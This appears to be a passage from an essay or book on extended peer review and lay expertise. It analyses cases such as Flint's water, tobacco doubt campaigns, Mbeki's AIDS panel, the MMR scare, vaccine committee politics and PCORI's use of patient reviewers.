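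Flint is less clearly a victory of outsiders over experts than the other cases. Edwards and Del Toral were leading specialists, and the residents needed a laboratory. But the specialists also needed the residents, who raised the alarm, opened their homes and kept pressing the issue. Walters began as a worried mother, and Collins and Evans's boundary would have kept her off a technical panel. She became knowledgeable because she had a stake. This supports Funtowicz and Ravetz's rule a little, since an organizer may be able to use people's stakes to identify who is likely to make the effort to learn.

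However, people can only raise the alarm about what they notice, and lead in water has no colour or taste. In an article for the International Water Association, a member of the Virginia Tech team reported that lead levels during the crisis were "not as bad as first feared", though still worrying. Lead exposure had been much worse in mid-2011, before the switch to the river, but there was no comparable outcry then. In 2014 the water happened to look and smell bad as well.

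The residents' success also made it harder to tell which later warnings to believe. In early 2016, after the city had returned to lake water, an outside environmental group questioned whether the water was safe to bathe in, although the relief agencies said it was. In a federal survey, nearly 80 per cent of residents said they had changed how they washed. That year, the surrounding county's cases of shigellosis, a bowel infection that spreads through poor hygiene, rose from about one a month to nearly fourteen. Edwards's team suspected that fear of bathing had made the outbreak worse, but could not prove it. Officials could not easily reassure people because they had given false assurances about lead. A decade after the switch back, The EDU Ledger reported that some experts thought the water had been clean for years, while others, including residents, still had doubts.

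### Whether scientists can speak for outsiders

Flint became a test of "virtual diversity" because Edwards took residents' complaints into an argument among experts. Collins and colleagues use the term for scientists acquiring interactional expertise in an outside group's field and bringing the group's knowledge into scientific debate themselves. They want this to be a new norm of science, which scientists would pursue as diligently as the truth about nature.

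Part of the argument made by Collins and colleagues is that even if sheep farmers were fairly represented among scientists, the few scientists working on Cumbrian fallout would almost certainly not include one. If one scientist in a thousand came from a hill-farming family, a group of twelve would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of including one. Collins and colleagues allow an exception where the missing experience is very common. When women entered primatology, for example, they paid attention to the behaviour of female animals, which male researchers had neglected.

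The arithmetic shows that a more representative profession would seldom include the right farmer by chance, but this is no argument against inviting one. Collins and colleagues answer that the farmer could not converse with the scientists. But the point about the pens required no radiochemistry, and they suggest that the ministry's mistakes might have been about little more than how sheep behave and the economics of keeping them. A scientist could have learned this by visiting a farm, or a farmer could have explained it in an afternoon.

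Translation has clearer advantages when the knowledge is harder to pass on. In Siribinha, a fishing village in north-eastern Brazil, researchers did long fieldwork among the fishers and compared their knowledge with the scientific classification of fish. The fishers knew when the local fish spawned, and the official fishing restrictions turned out to fall at the wrong time of year there. Changing the timing helped both the fishers and conservation, without any fisher having to become a scientist. Collins and colleagues warn that such work needs time and willing hosts. They fear a "lite" version, in which an investigator has a superficial conversation with a group and then feels entitled to speak for it.

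*Social Studies of Science* published their article in 2025 with four critical comments. In one, Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, used Flint to argue that translation loses too much. She called Edwards "exactly the type of translator" the proposal envisaged, and agreed that his intervention got the city off river water. But she thought his focus on lead had kept him from appreciating other problems, including Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia caused by bacteria in water. She feared that virtual diversity would erase the emotion and urgency in affected people's accounts, and their complex understanding of the problem and its solutions.

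Collins, Evans and Reyes-Galindo (2025) reply in *Virtual diversity revisited* that Edwards was not exactly what they had in mind, because a more complete translator would have dealt with all the complaints one way or another. They prefer to emphasize that Edwards solved one part of the problem and showed how someone might address the rest. But if a translator who misses something does not count as a proper translator, no failure can ever be evidence against virtual diversity.

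Parthasarathy's example also has a weakness, because Edwards's team did find high levels of the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease in large Flint buildings in late 2015. Its results helped reveal an outbreak that had killed about a dozen people. The residents' rashes fit her argument better. Federal health researchers later found that rashes had been unusually common while the city used river water, yet most people remember Flint only for lead. Residents disagreed about Edwards. One told Virginia Tech, Edwards's university, "Marc saved our lives", while a few others thought he had betrayed them by publicly attacking activists whose tests he considered unsound.

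Collins and colleagues defend taking the emotion out. They say that scientists must try to set heated commitments aside, and that someone has to distinguish local experts from committed stakeholders. They are plainly right about reading a lead test, because the result does not depend on how angry anyone is. But anger helped get 269 homes tested, and a resident's sense of urgency may help a scientist decide what to test first, so a translator who reports the complaint without the urgency could leave out something useful.

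Another critic, Laurent, objects in *Can democracy save children's lives?* to separating knowledge from politics in this way, and argues that virtual diversity will not produce trusted expertise without some process that also makes that expertise legitimate. Collins and colleagues answer that science and politics can mix as finely as oil and water in an emulsion and still be different substances. This is a fair reply, but it does not resolve Laurent's worry about trust, because Collins and colleagues would leave scientists to decide what to take from outsiders. In Cumbria, the farmers had stopped believing the scientists who would have made that decision.

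Collins's "imitation game" could help. In this test, someone from outside a group answers questions while trying to pass as a member, and a real member judges the answers. A ministry scientist who claimed to understand hill farming could take the test, with a farmer as the judge. The farmers could also read the scientist's report before it went to the committee and say whether it matched what they had meant. This would improve virtual diversity by adding a small amount of extended peer review.

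Others would rather work without a translator. *Flint community science leadership* reflects on a partnership in which residents and researchers together produced knowledge about what residents had gone through and how they had responded. Parthasarathy continues to favour this approach. The Ford School's *Shobita Parthasarathy on how to repair trust in science* (2026) summarizes a column in which she treats public distrust as a problem of innovation and expertise rather than communication. Joint work seems especially suitable for studying residents' own experience, but they will still want somebody like Edwards for the chemistry of corrosion.

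### Why the cases give no rate of success

Formal qualifications are evidently a poor guide to who has relevant knowledge. The Cumbrian farmers and the sprayers had no relevant scientific qualifications, and the experts who ignored them made avoidable mistakes. None of the cases requires relativism. The farmers expected fenced sheep to lose condition regardless of who observed them, and the people of Flint sent their samples to a university laboratory.

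The cases cannot show how often outsiders are right, because scholars chose them with hindsight. Suppose outsiders challenge experts in a thousand disputes, and sociologists write books about the ten most instructive victories. Readers would know of ten victories whether the outsiders were right in five hundred of the disputes or only twenty. But an organizer should expect a challenger to be right half the time if the number is five hundred, and one time in fifty if it is twenty.

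Collins and colleagues adopt a referee's remark that the celebrated cases are "probably rare". The remark concerns outsiders who become fluent in a science and join in the work, as the AIDS activists did, so it is not an estimate of how often outsiders are right. They also give no count. They chose their cautionary cases, such as the MMR vaccine, because the outsiders were wrong. Combining these with the celebrated cases would not produce a fair sample, because nobody chose either set at random.

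It is unclear whether to count groups or claims. The farm workers' union was right about gloves, but its claim about miscarriages was less well supported. Flint residents were right about the river water, but some later believed unfounded warnings about the lake water. These cases are two successes if we count groups, but a mixed result if we count claims. The size of the benefit is also uncertain. The Cumbrian scientists abandoned the pens on their own, so listening to the farmers would mainly have saved them time. In Flint, the state was ignoring warnings, and without the residents people might have gone on drinking the water for much longer.

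To estimate how often outsiders are right, someone would have to list their claims before knowing which were true. A regulator could record every specific objection it received from non-scientists in a year, ask independent specialists to investigate all of them, and publish the results. This would be laborious, but an organizer would learn more from it than from a fifth famous case.

She may not need the rate to decide whether to listen. If checking an objection costs £500 and missing a real error costs £1 million, checking is worthwhile as long as more than one objection in two thousand is right. This assumes a false objection does no harm beyond the wasted £500. That is probably true of a claim about sheep pens, but a false claim about the safety of bathing or vaccines can do a lot of damage while experts are still checking it.

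## Case histories in which denial gained a platform

A company that profits while a question stays open may want the review to last as long as possible. Funtowicz and Ravetz call for an extended peer community when either the uncertainty or the stakes are high. But if uncertainty can justify opening a review, anyone who gains from delay has a reason to manufacture it. Objections usually take less time to raise than to answer. A lobbyist can suggest in one sentence that the lead in a garden came from old paint, while a chemist may need weeks to trace it to the smelter.

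Suppose the council wants the smelter to fit better filters, and the company saves £100,000 for every day it delays. The company pays consultants £5,000 for each new objection to the evidence, and the council's experts take three weeks to answer each one. If the council deals with the objections one at a time and does nothing until it has finished, ten objections will cost the company £50,000 and save it £21 million, even if all of them are wrong.

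The company gains only because the council waits. If the council orders the filters now and answers the objections afterwards, which Funtowicz and Ravetz could advise without contradicting themselves, the company has wasted its £50,000. A closed committee of professors would be just as easy to stall if it refused to advise until it had answered every objection.

### The tobacco companies

By 1953 researchers had found that lung cancer patients were much more likely to smoke than other people, and had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. That December the heads of the big American tobacco companies met in New York and agreed to hire a public relations firm. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe the campaign that followed in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In January 1954 the companies published a "Frank Statement" in more than 400 newspapers, promising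 to pay for research on smoking and health. They put a geneticist, Clarence Cook Little, in charge of the science. They also sent nearly 177,000 doctors a booklet that presented the dangers of smoking as an open question.

An industry executive later explained the strategy in a memo, writing that "doubt is our product" and also "the means of establishing a controversy". Doubt and controversy are different, since a smoker can doubt a particular study without thinking that doctors are divided. *Controversy Over Uncertainty* (2010) criticizes a scholar for citing research on one as if it were about the other. The appearance of a controversy is more useful to a company than doubt, because it gives journalists a reason to quote both sides and politicians a reason to wait.

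The companies also paid for a good deal of respectable science. From 1979 to 1985 the physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the American National Academy of Sciences, helped R.J. Reynolds distribute $45 million for medical research. One recipient, Stanley Prusiner, later won a Nobel Prize for discovering prions, the infectious proteins that cause mad cow disease. A reviewer who examined such studies one by one might have found nothing wrong with them. But the companies favoured research on other causes of disease, such as genes and stress, which they could cite whenever someone blamed cigarettes. To notice this bias, a panel has to consider which studies were not funded as well as the ones that were.

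The campaign worked for decades. Oreskes and Conway report that smokers and their families filed 125 lawsuits over damage to health between 1954 and 1979. Only nine came to trial, and the companies lost none of them. Outsiders did much to end the companies' success in court. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for one of the companies, secretly copied about 4,000 pages of internal papers, which reached Stanton Glantz, a professor in San Francisco, in 1994. No journal referee would have asked for these papers, but leaked documents are among the extended facts that Funtowicz and Ravetz want reviewers to consider.

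### President Mbeki's panel

In the late 1990s South Africa considered giving the drug AZT to pregnant women with HIV, because trials had shown that it made them much less likely to infect their babies. The government shelved the plan in 1998, citing cost. In October 1999 President Thabo Mbeki gave a different reason, telling the upper house of parliament that AZT might be too toxic to use. He urged members to look up the "huge volume of literature" on the internet.

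In 2000 Mbeki set up an advisory panel on AIDS and gave about half the places to people who denied that HIV causes it. They included Peter Duesberg and David Rasnick, according to *Questioning the HIV-AIDS Hypothesis*. More than 5,000 scientists and doctors responded by signing the Durban Declaration, which stated that HIV causes AIDS. The panel's 2001 report contained two incompatible sets of recommendations. An ordinary reader could easily have concluded that scientists were evenly divided, although researchers had examined and rejected the denialists' case years before.

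*The adequacy of policy responses to the treatment needs of South Africans* gives a published estimate of the harm caused by the government's policy. Researchers compared the number of people who received antiretroviral drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number the country could reasonably have treated. They concluded that the delay led to the loss of more than 330,000 lives, or 2.2 million years of life, which is about seven years for each untreated patient. A further 35,000 babies were born with HIV and lost 1.6 million years of life, or about forty-six years each.

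Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, made a rougher estimate of 105,000 babies. He assumed that 70,000 babies a year were catching HIV from their mothers and that, over three years, drugs would have protected half of them. That would be true only if the programme had reached every infected mother from its first day, so the lower figure is more believable.

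Neither figure measures the effect of the panel alone. Nattrass (2006), in *AIDS and the Scientific Governance of Medicine in South Africa*, describes Mbeki and his health minister's persistent antipathy to antiretroviral drugs. They first questioned the science of AIDS, then resisted treatment programmes directly. A president with these views could have delayed treatment without a panel, but the panel let Mbeki present his policy as caution about an open question.

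Mbeki's panel resembles extended peer review in that he invited people whom the specialists would have left out, but he did not invite the public. Many South African patients agreed with the specialists. In 2002 the Treatment Action Campaign, a group that people with HIV had helped to found, persuaded the Constitutional Court to order the government to provide a drug that helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. A panel that included a few of those patients would probably have given better advice.

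### How to recognize a counterfeit controversy

Weinel, a Cardiff sociologist who later joined Collins and Evans in the debate over post-truth, calls a dispute like Mbeki's a *counterfeit scientific controversy*, meaning one that looks scientific to the public but is not taking place among the relevant experts. He introduces the idea by imagining a man who wakes up believing that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer and sends out a press release. Newspapers report it, kiwi-eaters with cancer come forward, and campaigners demand a ban. Weinel thinks a government should not even appoint a commission, because people could imagine endless risks and no budget could pay to investigate them all.

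He proposes four tests, and a controversy is counterfeit if it fails any of them.

| Test | What a policymaker should ask | Weinel's example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual continuity | Does the claim try to fit with existing science as far as it can? | A book chapter blaming HIV on aliens, the CIA and the Illuminati |
| Expertise | Does the person who started the dispute have relevant skill, certified or not? | Mbeki on AZT |
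| Constitutive work | Has anyone done research that supports the claim? | Andrew Wakefield on the MMR vaccine |
| Explicit argument | Are the experts still arguing about it? | Joseph Weber on gravitational-wave detectors |

The first example is real. In 2000 South Africa's health minister sent copies of the chapter to every provincial health department.

Weinel judges Mbeki's case on the basis of expertise. Mbeki had no training in pharmacology. He learned about AZT from a manuscript by a lawyer, Anthony Brink, and apparently from websites run by people who denied that HIV causes AIDS. A few months before his speech, he briefly consulted a small group of scientists, but he kept in touch only with those who agreed with him. According to Weinel, someone who only reads papers cannot tell which ones specialists take seriously, because people learn this by talking to specialists.

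This explains well how Mbeki went wrong, but it is a poor reason for calling the controversy counterfeit. If pharmacologists had been divided over AZT, their dispute would still have been genuine when a president with no training mentioned it. Mbeki could also have passed a test of the speaker's expertise by letting a sympathetic biochemist give the speech.

The last test gives a stronger argument against Mbeki. After an intensive search, Weinel found only one peer-reviewed paper that clearly concluded that the risks of AZT outweighed its benefits, and it appeared the month after the speech. None of the papers that Brink had cited against using AZT to protect babies reached that conclusion. In *Martin Weinel's critique of Mbeki*, Brink replies as though Weinel had called AZT incontestably safe for pregnant women. Weinel accepts that a claim in a counterfeit controversy may turn out to be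 true, but argues that a minister in such a controversy has no ongoing scientific debate to wait for.

Outsiders can struggle to tell whether specialists have settled a dispute. In 1992 the physicist Joseph Weber lobbied the American Congress not to fund LIGO, a very expensive gravitational-wave detector. He said his own, much cheaper type of detector was sensitive enough, and he could cite two published papers in support. Other physicists had rejected his claims at conferences during the 1980s but had published almost nothing about them. One of them finally published a refutation in 1992, mainly so that LIGO's supporters would have something to show Congress. The literature available in 1991 would have misled even a careful politician who read all of it. Specialists who want outsiders to accept that a question is settled should write down how they settled it.

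Officials who apply Weinel's tests could also silence people who are right. In the summer of 2014, Flint residents who blamed the river water for their rashes had no relevant training and no systematic data, and no experts were arguing about their claims. An official who applied the tests mechanically would have ignored the residents. Weinel accepts expertise gained by experience and research by people without qualifications, so the residents would have done much better on the tests once they had sampled their water, but they needed someone to listen before then. The tests are safer if officials use them only when someone asserts that scientists are divided. A resident who reports brown water is asking for a water test, which officials can carry out whether or not scientists agree.

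Caudill (2020), in *Expertise in Political Contexts*, recommends the tests to critics of governments that ignore scientific advice. The tests would help these critics more than they would help an adviser inside the government. Weinel admits that Mbeki would probably have acted the same way even if the paper had already existed.

### The MMR scare and the parents' questions

British doctors began giving children the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella in 1988. In February 1998 the gastroenterologist Andrew Wakefield and his colleagues published a paper in *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, describing twelve children with bowel disease and developmental disorders. The parents of eight of them said that their child's behaviour had changed soon after the vaccination. Wakefield and his colleagues wrote that they "did not prove an association". At a press conference, however,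 Wakefield questioned the safety of the combined vaccine and suggested giving three separate ones.

In England, about 92 per cent of two-year-olds had received MMR in the mid-1990s. By 2003–04 the figure had fallen to 80 per cent, below the roughly 95 per cent needed to stop measles from spreading. It did not pass 90 per cent again until 2011–12. England and Wales had 56 confirmed cases of measles in 1998 and more than 1,300 in 2008.

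Most of the parents who suspected the vaccine were sincere, and many had seen signs of autism soon after the injection, which would have persuaded almost anyone. If 600,000 children a year have the vaccine soon after their first birthday and one in 500 is autistic, 1,200 of those vaccinated each year will be autistic. If their parents first notice the signs at some point in the following year, about 46 families will do so within two weeks of the injection by coincidence. After ten years there would be more than 400 such families. Collins and colleagues describe such a parent's experience as "emotionally overwhelming but statistically meaningless".

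In 2002 Danish researchers compared the records of more than half a million vaccinated and unvaccinated children and found that autism was no more common among the vaccinated.

Collins and colleagues accuse prominent scholars in science studies of siding with the parents. They name Sheila Jasanoff and Brian Wynne as the leaders, and say that none of those involved has publicly reconsidered. According to Evans's notes from a workshop at Lancaster University in March 2008, Wynne and Ravetz both said that the parents were asking "relevant questions" and that others were dismissing them unreasonably. These notes come from an opponent of both men, and Ravetz has apparently not responded to them in print. Even if they are accurate, someone can think a question relevant and still expect the answer to be no. But researchers had answered the main question several times by 2008, so it is fair to ask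 what further response Ravetz thought the parents deserved.

The anthropologist Melissa Leach gives the fullest defence of the parents, and Collins and colleagues cite her work as an example of the attitude they dislike. In *MMR mobilisation* (2005), Leach treats the parents' campaign as "citizen science" based on experience. She argues that the two sides were doing different kinds of science. The parents and their allies examined individual children in detail, while health officials looked at rates in whole populations. A parent wanted to know what had happened to her own child, which population rates could not show.

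Leach is right that a large study, because it measures averages, can miss an effect that occurs in very few children. But detailed examination has a worse problem, because a doctor who sees only children whose parents suspect the vaccine cannot tell a rare injury from a coincidence, however carefully he examines them. Leach also emphasizes that the two campaigns used similar tactics, such as exposing each other's funding and cultivating journalists. This helps explain why the quarrel was so bitter, but it does not make the two sides' evidence equally strong.

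Her account is better on how the scare grew. A solicitor had been collecting cases since the early 1990s, well before Wakefield's paper, and by the early 2000s several thousand families had joined a legal action against the manufacturers. They received £15 million in legal aid, a significant part of which went to research by Wakefield and other scientists. The money came from a public fund for people who could not afford lawyers, a very different source from a tobacco company's budget. Conservatives also saw a political opportunity and presented single vaccines as a matter of individual choice, while the prime minister, Tony Blair, added to suspicion by refusing to say whether his son had received MMR.

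Scholars who share Leach's approach have paid some attention to the outcome. STEPS Centre's *Measles, MMR and vaccines* (2019), from a research centre that Leach once directed, calls Wakefield's claims discredited and draws on her later work to explain why parents had believed them. It also warns against blaming every missed vaccination on fear. Britain had just lost its measles-free status, partly because appointments were inconvenient and families had moved between health authorities.

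A 2001 review by the Medical Research Council came closer to extended peer review than anything else in the affair, because it involved autistic people and advocacy groups as well as leading specialists. According to spiked's *Andrew Wakefield misguided maverick* (2002), a hostile opinion piece, the review found that nobody had proved a link and that the epidemiological evidence did not support one. Wakefield, himself a doctor, had declined an invitation to submit his case, reportedly because some of the reviewers had agreed to advise the vaccine manufacturers in court. That was a reasonable complaint about those reviewers. Still, the outsiders who took part did not turn the review against the evidence.

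### A vaccine committee replaced from above

In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices recommends which vaccines people should have and when. Its members are mostly specialists, but it reserves a seat for a consumer representative, who speaks about the social side of vaccination. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longstanding critic of vaccines, dismissed all seventeen members. He said that the committee had too many conflicts of interest and that replacing them all would restore public trust. He then chose the new members, including several known for criticizing vaccines. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending the hepatitis B vaccine for all newborns.

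Medical organizations sued, and a federal court issued an injunction that paused Kennedy's remaking of the committee. The government had appealed by May 2026, according to Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026). The American Public Health Association, one of the plaintiffs, says it is continuing its case. In August, Roll Call's *Kennedy looks for new members for revamped vaccine committee* (2026) reported that Kennedy was also seeking members for a second advisory body, which had last met in 2024. In September, *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) reported that regulators had approved a new flu vaccine that tested well in older adults, while federal recommendations on how to use vaccines had stalled. On 10 November, IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026) quoted advice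 to check other sources before believing what the Centers for Disease Control publishes.

Kennedy dismissed the committee's members and chose their successors himself, so he did not extend the committee to the public. Caudill takes a milder example from a study by Darrin Durant. A new Australian government dismantled the Climate Commission in 2013 and gave places on another advisory body to people who favoured doing little about climate change. Caudill also describes a plan in the first Trump administration for an internal group to refute the consensus on climate change. Senators who objected to it called it an "adversarial peer review". These governments already had the power to appoint people, so none of them needed outsiders to have a right to take part.

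Advocates of extended peer review cannot simply disown Kennedy, however, because they often share his complaints that experts are too close to industry and ignore worried parents, and sometimes those complaints are right. The difference lies in the remedy. A council that suspected its toxicologists of bias could add critics to the panel and make all the members answer each other in public. Replacing the whole panel removes the people best able to notice the new members' mistakes. Splitting the power to appoint among several bodies would also help, since a minister could then fill only some of the seats.

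### When the facts stand in for something else

The label "post-normal" can make settled findings look open. *The Future Is Not What it Used to Be*, a review in Times Higher Education, discusses a book in which the political scientist Jörg Friedrichs compares research on climate change with forecasts of when oil will run short, and counts both as post-normal science. The reviewer agrees that both involve high stakes, but thinks it a mistake to treat their uncertainties as the same kind. He found the prediction that greenhouse gases will warm the planet much more solid than any date for the peak of oil production. Events have supported him, since the planet has kept warming while oil production has kept rising after many of the dates forecast for its peak.

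Friedrichs applied Funtowicz and Ravetz's scheme correctly, since high stakes alone are enough to make a field post-normal. This makes the scheme risky, because a lobbyist who learns that climate research is post-normal may tell the public that it is as shaky as an oil forecast. Reviewers can prevent this by stating how uncertain each claim is instead of attaching one label to the whole field.

The political scientist Frank Fischer doubts that presenting the evidence better would change deniers' minds. In *Knowledge politics and post-truth in climate denial* (2019), he argues that the dispute over facts is a proxy for a dispute about values. His main evidence is the journalist Naomi Klein's report from a conference of climate deniers at the Heartland Institute, an American think tank. Speakers spent more time on policy than on temperature, and they feared higher taxes, more regulation and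 the loss of American freedom. The institute's president, Joseph Bast, said that climate change gave the left a reason to do everything it already wanted to do, and that this was why conservatives had decided to take another look at the science.

Fischer concludes that fact-checking alone will not end the dispute, because deniers ask who produced the numbers and whether to trust them. *Social constructivism and post-truth* (2024) describes the challenge to the evidence as a pretext for other concerns. If so, answering each objection is partly a waste of time, because the objector will find another.

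One conference of committed activists is weak evidence about everyone who doubts climate science, and the explanation fits some of the other cases badly. Tobacco executives had a product to sell. Many MMR parents did not object to vaccination until they thought they had seen it hurt their child, and a clear explanation of how the timing could be a coincidence might have persuaded some of them. A denier's motive also does not determine whether he is right about the temperature, so someone still has to check his claims.

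Fischer's view suggests that a panel chair could ask a climate sceptic which policies he would oppose even if the forecasts were correct. Weinel's treatment of Mbeki also supports asking this. Weinel would have had no scientific complaint if Mbeki had said he did not want to depend on foreign drug companies or would rather spend the money elsewhere, and voters could then have argued openly about those reasons. If the sceptic would oppose all the policies, his argument belongs mainly in the political phase, where he has as much right to be heard as anyone. Some people will refuse to answer, because raising a scientific objection sounds more respectable than saying they dislike taxes.

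### Denial with credentials

Collins and Evans hoped that a limit on participation might calm people who feared that widening it would "open the floodgates of unreason". In these cases, much of the unreason came from within science, and admitting only people with degrees in science or medicine would not have excluded Little, Seitz, Duesberg or Wakefield. Little had been president of a university, and Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences. Duesberg was a professor at Berkeley with a distinguished career in research on viruses and cancer, as the science-advice network INGSA (2017) notes. Wakefield's paper had passed peer review at one of the world's best-known medical journals.

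A boundary based on specialism would do better. It would exclude Seitz, who was an expert on the physics of solids and had no special standing on lung cancer. Duesberg is harder to exclude because he knew a great deal about the family of viruses to which HIV belongs, although he had not worked on HIV itself. Wakefield would have passed, and Weinel accepts that he had enough expertise to know what he was talking about. To deal with him, a panel would have had to notice that his paper did not support what he told the press.

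The failures of a closed community do not show that an open one would be safer. A journal that publishes one bad paper by a professor might publish ten if it also had to accept papers from lobbyists. Extended peer review may also have escaped capture so far because few extended panels could cost anyone money. Tobacco companies spent millions to influence doctors, newspapers and courts because all three could hurt them. If a residents' panel could close a smelter, the smelter's owners would take much more interest in who sat on the panel.

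But outsiders have also caught denial that insiders missed. Brian Deer, a newspaper reporter, revealed in 2004 that Wakefield had been working for the lawyers preparing the case against the vaccine's manufacturers. The lawyers paid him more than £400,000 in all. Deer later found that the published descriptions of the twelve children did not match their medical records. In some cases, doctors or parents had worried about the child's development before the vaccination. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010, twelve years after publishing it. Its reviewers had judged the paper from the manuscript alone, as reviewers normally do, without seeing the children's records.

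## Experiments and measurements: what changes when non-scientists judge

The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which the US Congress authorized in 2010, funds research that helps patients choose between treatments. Patients score its grant applications alongside scientists. Because PCORI keeps scores for every application, its records are a better guide to what usually happens than case histories chosen with hindsight. Its review process is the nearest thing to a working trial of Funtowicz and Ravetz's proposal, although the panels judge research plans rather than the evidence behind a public decision.

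### Patients on a grant panel

PCORI solves the membership problem with a quota of two scientists to one patient and one "stakeholder" on its panels. Stakeholders include doctors, hospitals, insurers, industry and policymakers. Patients include people with a disease, people at risk of it, unpaid carers and patient advocates. Reviewers score each application from 1 (exceptional) to 9 (poor), meet to discuss the more promising half, and then score again.

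*Engaging patients and stakeholders in research proposal review* (Fleurence, Forsythe and colleagues, 2014) describes the first round of review, which took place in November 2012 and had two phases. In the first, 363 scientists scored 480 applications. In the second, 59 scientists, 21 patients and 31 stakeholders scored applications before and after a meeting. The scientists' scores agreed little with the others' before the meeting and much better after it. Only 13 of the 25 applications with the best final scores had been in the scientists' original top 25.

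The patients were not necessarily responsible for the other twelve, because the second phase also added a meeting and relied on a much smaller group of scientists. Different groups of scientists can also rank the same work differently. In 2014 the organizers of NIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees of specialists, and each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A second panel made up only of scientists might therefore have replaced twelve of PCORI's winners too.

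Studies of ordinary grant panels seem to suggest the opposite, but their figures are percentages of all proposals, not of winners. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites some that estimate discussion moves only 10 to 13 per cent of proposals across the funding line. At PCORI, twelve applications entered the top 25 and twelve left it, which together is 5 per cent of the 480 submitted, though probably a larger share of those that reached the second phase. The ranking changed a good deal in the first round, but the results don't show who changed it.

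In a later cycle, which ended in August 2013, about half of each group's scores changed by more than a point after discussion (PCORI 2013). Changes of more than two points were more common among patients (26 per cent) and stakeholders (31 per cent) than among scientists (16 per cent). These figures show the size of the changes but not their direction. Patients may have deferred to scientists, or they may have started with more extreme scores.

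The largest analysis, *Scientist, Patient, and Stakeholder Roles in Research Application Review* by Forsythe, Frank and colleagues, covers five cycles from 2013 to 2015, in which 535 reviewers scored 1,312 applications and PCORI funded 121. It found that scientists scored more harshly before discussion, averaging 4.9 against 4.2 for both patients and stakeholders. Discussion brought the groups' scores closer together. The scientists' initial rating of technical merit was the best predictor of the final scores in all three groups. Applications that patients and stakeholders thought likely to improve care also had a better chance of funding, even after the analysis controlled for factors such as the applicant's experience.

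This is fairly good evidence against the fear that a mixed panel will treat expertise as one opinion among many. Patients seem to have accepted the scientists' view of whether a study would work, while keeping their own view of whether it was worth doing. One patient told PCORI that technical merit prevails because "if you cannot perform the study then the money is poorly spent". However, PCORI built some of this deference into the procedure. It required scientists, but not other reviewers, to score technical merit, and scientists chaired the panels. A well-designed panel can therefore keep the two questions apart, as Collins and Evans recommend, but a panel without those rules might not.

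The reviewers were mostly pleased. *Researchers, Patients, and Stakeholders Evaluating Comparative-Effectiveness Research* (Forsythe, Frank and colleagues, 2018) reports a survey with 925 responses, in which more than 80 per cent of each group said other reviewers had influenced their final scores. Reviewers valued patients and stakeholders for their sense of whether a study was practical. One patient gave the example of judging whether a study expected too much of its participants, which resembles the farm workers' contribution on 2,4,5-T. About twenty respondents, a third of them patients or stakeholders, worried that patients and stakeholders lacked technical expertise. Fewer than ten patients and stakeholders complained that scientists dominated.

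But people who feel out of place may not complain. In an earlier interview, a reviewer described "self-censorship on the part of patients", who felt they had no right to an opinion. PCORI's own staff also ran these studies, and reviewers' satisfaction is not evidence that they chose better research. To test that, someone would have to follow the twelve applications that entered the top 25 and the twelve they displaced, and compare how useful their results were.

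A pilot at the University of Wisconsin–Madison separated the two judgments further. According to *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding*, experts reviewed the proposals first, and a community committee with intensive training then reviewed them for their value to the community. Nine projects received money they would not have received under the usual method. Because the experts had already checked the science, the committee could change the priorities without much risk of funding an unsound study.

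PCORI also asks patients to review finished research reports, and PCORI (2020) says it had done so for four years. This is closer to what Funtowicz and Ravetz proposed. A direct test of their proposal would use evidence on a disputed policy, such as the smelter. Researchers could plant errors in the evidence, send it to randomly drawn panels, some with non-scientists and some without, and count the errors each kind of panel caught. PCORI did not randomly assign applications to open and closed panels, and its records contain no test of what happens when an organized group wants the panel to fail.

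### Passing as a specialist

A quota sets the number of outsiders to admit, but doesn't identify which of them know enough to discuss the science. Collins proposed testing for this knowledge with a version of the imitation game in which a judge questions both a specialist and an outsider pretending to be one. If the judge cannot tell them apart, the outsider has interactional expertise, meaning command of the field's language.

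Collins took the test himself after nearly a decade among gravitational-wave physicists. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports the result. A physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist. Nine more physicists then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not decide, and the other two picked Collins as the physicist.

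The rules of the game, which *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) lists, helped Collins. They excluded mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised his doctorate, and provided for some editing to remove obvious signs of style. Because mathematics is a large part of physics, the game shows that Collins could discuss the subject like a physicist, but not that he could have checked a physicist's calculation. This matters less than it may seem for a review panel, whose members mostly talk, but a panel that relied entirely on people who could discuss physics without being able to check the calculations would miss errors in them.

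In 2015 Collins tried again, after several years of less contact with the field. He and eight other people each answered eight new questions, and several groups marked the 72 answers without knowing who had written them. Each answer could earn one to four points, so a person's total could range from 8 to 32.

| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by two physicists from other fields |
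|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 22 |
| Three astronomers from the same department | 19 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 18 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 18 |

The first column supports drawing the boundary around specialists rather than scientists. Astronomers who worked down the corridor from the gravitational-wave physicists and had attended their seminars did only slightly better than social scientists. But there were only three astronomers and two social scientists, so one unusually well-read person could have changed the result.

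Collins's own marking shows how such expertise goes out of date. He gave the physicists low marks on a question about building detectors underground, because he believed the main reason was to escape changes in gravity caused by the weather. He would have been right ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that ripples in the ground were the more serious problem, and Collins had missed the change. The same may happen to a patient advocate or retired furnaceman, so a council should ask when its experts last had contact with the work as well as how much they once knew.

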